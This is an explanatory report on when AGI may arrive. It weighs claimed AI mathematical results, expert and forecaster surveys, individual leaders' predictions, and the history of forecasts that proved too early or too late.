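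It is less clear whether the proof contains a new idea. It runs to 166 pages, and James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, found it "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. The proof may contain an important new method, but until someone finds and explains it, the proof is better evidence of AI's problem-solving power than of its ability to produce new ideas.

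People also posed the problem, brought the field close to a solution, and decided when to put the agents to work on it. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, said everyone agreed that this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved a related problem involving a different set of equations. It later acknowledged that they had solved that problem first. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours about where OpenAI's proof came from had circulated before the announcement, and that the company denied all the allegations.

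In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said the others might contain errors. Even a mathematician who read one manuscript a week would need about 14 years to read them all, so nobody can yet say how many are correct, let alone how many matter. Ernest Davis's question about how many problems the AI attempted applies here too. Zvi mentions in passing an even bigger claim from November, a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis obtained with Anthropic's Claude, but he had not examined it.

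### Human-level by which standard?

The software results are the best evidence that AI could meet the standard in OpenAI's charter, which is to outperform people at most valuable work. Agents finish many long software tasks alone and faster than a professional. But software is only one part of the economy, and METR's pass mark is ordinary professional performance, so a pass shows only that an agent matched people at the task. The Navier–Stokes proof would count as outperforming people, but very few people work in that field.

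OpenAI's internal figures count against the claim that Astra meets the charter. A researcher who needed help with more than half of her half-day tasks would not be outperforming her colleagues, and these tasks come from the company that knows its agents best. Much stronger evidence for the claim would be a new run of the Remote Labor Index in which clients preferred the AI's work on most projects, across enough occupations to represent the economy.

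Even a large amount of office work would count for little under Hassabis's standard, except as evidence of consistency and planning. The Navier–Stokes proof comes closer to meeting the standard, since few mathematicians have solved a problem that hard, but people had already posed the question. Success in the study by Kirgis and colleagues would fall short for the same reason. A model would meet the creative part of his definition if it thought of a conjecture by itself and mathematicians then chose to spend years on it. No result published so far has been shown to meet that part.

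## How experts divide on when AGI will come

AI researchers tend to predict in surveys that human-level AI will arrive near the middle of the century, while several people who run AI companies expect it within about three years. Much of the gap exists because the two groups were predicting different things, but some of it remains even between people who use the same definition.

### What AI researchers expect

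In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, published a panel report, *Future of AI Research*. The panel had surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The question was about whether a method would work, not when AGI would arrive, though people often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far off. The question also leaves unclear whether a language model with a long reasoning stage and a file of notes counts as a current approach scaled up or as something new.

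Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It asks them when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It separately asks when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year by which each has a 50% chance of happening, according to the combined answers.

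| Survey | People surveyed | Better at every task | Every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the first three surveys. AI Impacts published the fourth in September 2026 and announced it in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The fourth survey's dates come from a Hungarian report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

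Over eight years, the expected wait for machines that are better than humans at every task fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports an earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013, in which respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. That survey's definition required machines to do only most human professions, about as well as a typical person. So researchers in 2024 expected a much harder feat by about the same date.

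The AI Impacts definition is also far stricter than most definitions of AGI. "Every task" includes laying bricks and performing surgery, and the machine has to be both better and cheaper than a person. Someone could agree with Chen and colleagues that AGI has already arrived and still answer 2042.

### The same event, seventy years apart

In 2023 the answers to the two questions were 69 years apart. This is odd, because a job consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every job, so the dates should be close together.

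AI Impacts put different questions to different random groups, so the respondents may not have been careless. But random assignment makes it unlikely that one group contained more sceptics, so the questions probably caused most of the gap, though Grace and colleagues say they don't know how. They point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all of them.

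A smaller change of wording also affected the answers. Half the participants estimated how many years it would take for an event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half estimated how likely it was to happen within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines outperforming humans at every task, the first wording gave a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second gave the same chance within 34 years. The published figure of 2047 combines the two.

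This wording changed the forecast by 17 years, more than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift was still real, because AI Impacts used both wordings each time, and even the wording that produced later dates gave a shorter wait in 2023 than the combined answers had in 2022. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers have changed their minds than of when AGI will come.

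AI Impacts' method of combining the answers can also mislead. The group fits a probability curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, although neither thinks the odds are even. The actual answers in 2023 varied very widely.

### Forecasters and prediction sites

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, defined as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median respondent gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date was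 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

These dates are conditional, meaning that they assume AGI does arrive before 2100. For a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of that and a conditional median of 2050, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%

The forecaster's overall chance reaches 50% only when her conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which happens some time after 2050. A news report that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would therefore overstate her confidence. The question is also about when most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists. Given the reaction to Astra, that could be years after the system arrives.

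On the prediction site Metaculus, the median date for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. In July 2026, six weeks before Astra's release, about 1,900 forecasters put the "first general AI system" at October 2032, slightly later than the forecast a year earlier. The forecast for a separate Metaculus question, about "weakly general AI", was August 2028. The stricter "general AI" question requires a robot that can assemble a model car, so robotics may account for much of the four-year difference.

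From 1 to 9 October 2026, after Astra's release, the technology site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not originally trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those who answered, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Only 3.9% thought it was impossible.

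So 66% thought that AGI was here or at most five years away, which is much earlier than 2042 or 2050. But the poll included only 103 people. Even if they were a random sample, the true share who think AGI exists could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%.

In the same poll, 52.4% of respondents thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% and 52.4% add up to 118.4%, at least 18% must have held both views. Someone can therefore expect AGI soon while believing, as most of the AAAI's respondents did, that today's methods are not enough.

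### Who answers, and when

AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, down from 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

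With so few replies, a modest difference of this kind matters. Suppose half of those who reply expect human-level AI by some date, but only a third of those who don't reply would say so. The true share is then

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.35, or 35%

In its earlier surveys, AI Impacts paid participants, told them little about the subject beforehand, and found that most groups replied at similar rates. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. But this also means that more than nine in ten had not studied the question closely, and their expertise is in building AI, which is a different skill from forecasting.

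AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws names from. If their staff expect AGI sooner than other researchers do, the published dates are later than the field as a whole expects.

The delay before publication matters even more because the field moves so fast. The answers in the latest survey were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Someone who read the survey in the month of Astra's release, when the best models' time horizon was a working week, was reading opinions given when it was about an hour or less.

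### What individuals predict

| Forecaster | Date of statement | Forecast | What would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | 2026 or 2027, or not much later | AI at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields |
| Shane Legg | September 2026 | 50% by 2028 | Minimal AGI |
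| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | Five to ten years | All human cognitive abilities, plus physical skill |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Two to three years | AGI |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | About ten years | AI that can do any economically valuable task as well as people |
| Gary Marcus | Mid-2026 | Not this decade | The same as Hassabis in January |
| Yann LeCun | 2026 | "One day", with no date | Machines as intelligent as people in all domains |

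Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave his estimate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and LeCun spoke to Manyika. CNA reports Legg's forecast. In *The Day After AGI* (2026), Digital Watch's transcript of a Davos session, Amodei stands by his earlier date. He said he could see AGI taking a few years but found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

Hassabis's forecast has changed the most. In December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away. At the Davos session on 20 January he repeated his estimate of a 50% chance by the end of the decade, but in another interview there he said five to ten years, or 2031 to 2036. He gave the longer estimate when using his strictest definition of AGI, so he may have had a more capable system in mind. In February he said five to eight years, according to Business Standard (2026). By late spring his forecast was "2030 plus or minus a year", and Marcus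 mocked the change by presenting him as disagreeing with himself. In October he told the Wall Street Journal's magazine that AGI was two to three years away and that he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to Tom's Guide.

In nine months, the middle of his range moved from about 2033 to about 2029. He gave the progress of autonomous agents as one reason. The change would be a sensible response to new evidence if his definition of AGI stayed the same, but the report of the October interview doesn't say whether he still requires a machine to equal Einstein and an athlete.

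Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, forecasts a narrower event, the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance before 2029. By 10 November, he and his colleagues all expected it in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

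METR's study of Anthropic was the main reason for the change. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November.

Lifland and colleagues then projected the trend in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. These methods are not independent, because most rely on figures from Anthropic or on METR's study of the company. The evidence behind that study is partly secret. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and warned that its modelling might contain errors. A model that gave the observed result a 4% chance may also be wrong in ways that affect its new forecast.

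The condition "without a deliberate slowdown" is also easy to overlook. If someone gives a 70% chance of such a system by a certain date without a slowdown, but a 40% chance that governments or companies will slow development enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 42% (0.7 × 0.6).

### Why the forecasts differ

Commercial interest, a common explanation for early forecasts, does not fully account for them. Company leaders expect faster progress than most experts, and a belief that AGI is near helps them raise money. But Hassabis and Amodei both run AI laboratories, and in January their predicted dates for AGI were years apart. Kokotajlo has no model to sell and wants an industry-wide pause, yet his forecast is among the earliest. At Davos, Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's slower timeline because it would be better for the world.

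There is better evidence that people choose their public words for effect. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. A political motive like this could make a forecast sound more urgent just as easily as a commercial one.

There is some evidence that closeness to unreleased systems helps explain the divide. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. But the sample is small, and people who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to join the companies building it, in which case their beliefs would predate their inside knowledge.

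Kokotajlo's change of mind is more revealing because he was outside the companies both before and after it. After learning something about how Anthropic uses AI internally, he moved his forecast earlier by a year or more. Inside information can therefore change someone's forecast without a change of employer. But insiders aren't necessarily right, since people who work with a new system every day may also pay too much attention to its best results.

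Experts' forecasts differ less by academic discipline than one might expect. In 2022 AI Impacts surveyed only researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it added four other venues, two of them broad AI conferences. Respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes a survey in which economists, technology workers and professional forecasters all expected significant advances by 2030. These surveys did not compare, say, engineers with philosophers, who may still differ. Where people had studied mattered more. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

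Differing definitions are the best-supported explanation for the disagreement, because AI Impacts in effect ran an experiment when it gave random groups different questions. They also explain how Legg and Hassabis, who founded the same company, could give such different dates in January. But they can't explain why Marcus, who says he shares Hassabis's definition, rules out AGI this decade while Hassabis now expects it in 2028 or 2029.

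Many of these forecasters disagree about whether AI will soon speed up its own development. Amodei expects models that are good at coding and research to help build better models, which will then do the same. He accepts that AI can't speed up every part of this loop, since companies still have to make chips and wait for training to finish. Hassabis doubted at Davos that the loop could work without human involvement in fields where checking an answer requires an experiment. Field and colleagues report that the researchers they interviewed agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, but made different predictions about what would happen after AI could do that development by itself.

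AI Impacts also asked researchers about an argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly right. People who agree fully about what current systems can do may therefore still give dates decades apart.

### Predictions that came too early

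Leading early AI researchers were badly wrong about when human-level machines would arrive, despite their expertise and knowledge of the field's latest results. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine able to read Shakespeare and grease a car was three to eight years away, though he later disputed the quotation.

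Some recent predictions have also overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by 4 September and counted only one as correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

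### Predictions that came too late

When predicting test scores and company revenue rather than human-level AI, forecasters have lately made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Todd sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and some of the forecasts are his own.

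| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
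| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what those leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others that many readers thought extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts. Events moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

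Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he gave too much weight to the possibility that it would return to its old pace. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. A score that rises from 2% to 4% seems barely to have moved, and a forecaster might expect 6% next. But if the score is doubling, the next results are 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%.

The largest forecasting error concerned mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median estimate was that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is right, AI did so in September 2026. Respondents in 2023 had expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved such a problem. Todd had given only a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Sceptics made the same mistake. When Eric Schmidt, the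 former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

A prediction of 2054 can be proved too slow on any day before then, but Simon's prediction could not be proved too fast until his twenty years were up. Counting failures soon after a burst of progress therefore makes long-range forecasters look more cautious than they are. This doesn't explain most of the errors in the table, because those forecasts were for dates only a year or two ahead.

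Most forecasters expected AI to have had no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and according to Todd it hasn't. But AI has passed tests much sooner than people expected. Someone who defines AGI by test results therefore has good reason to expect it earlier. The case for an earlier date is weaker for someone who, like Karpathy, defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task, because most of the forecasts that failed were not about whole jobs.

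AI Impacts' surveys contain a similar contrast. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their date for machines that are better than humans at every task from 2061 to 2047. But AI Impacts also asked in both years about 18 specific milestones that such machines would have to reach, and researchers moved 15 of them later and three earlier.
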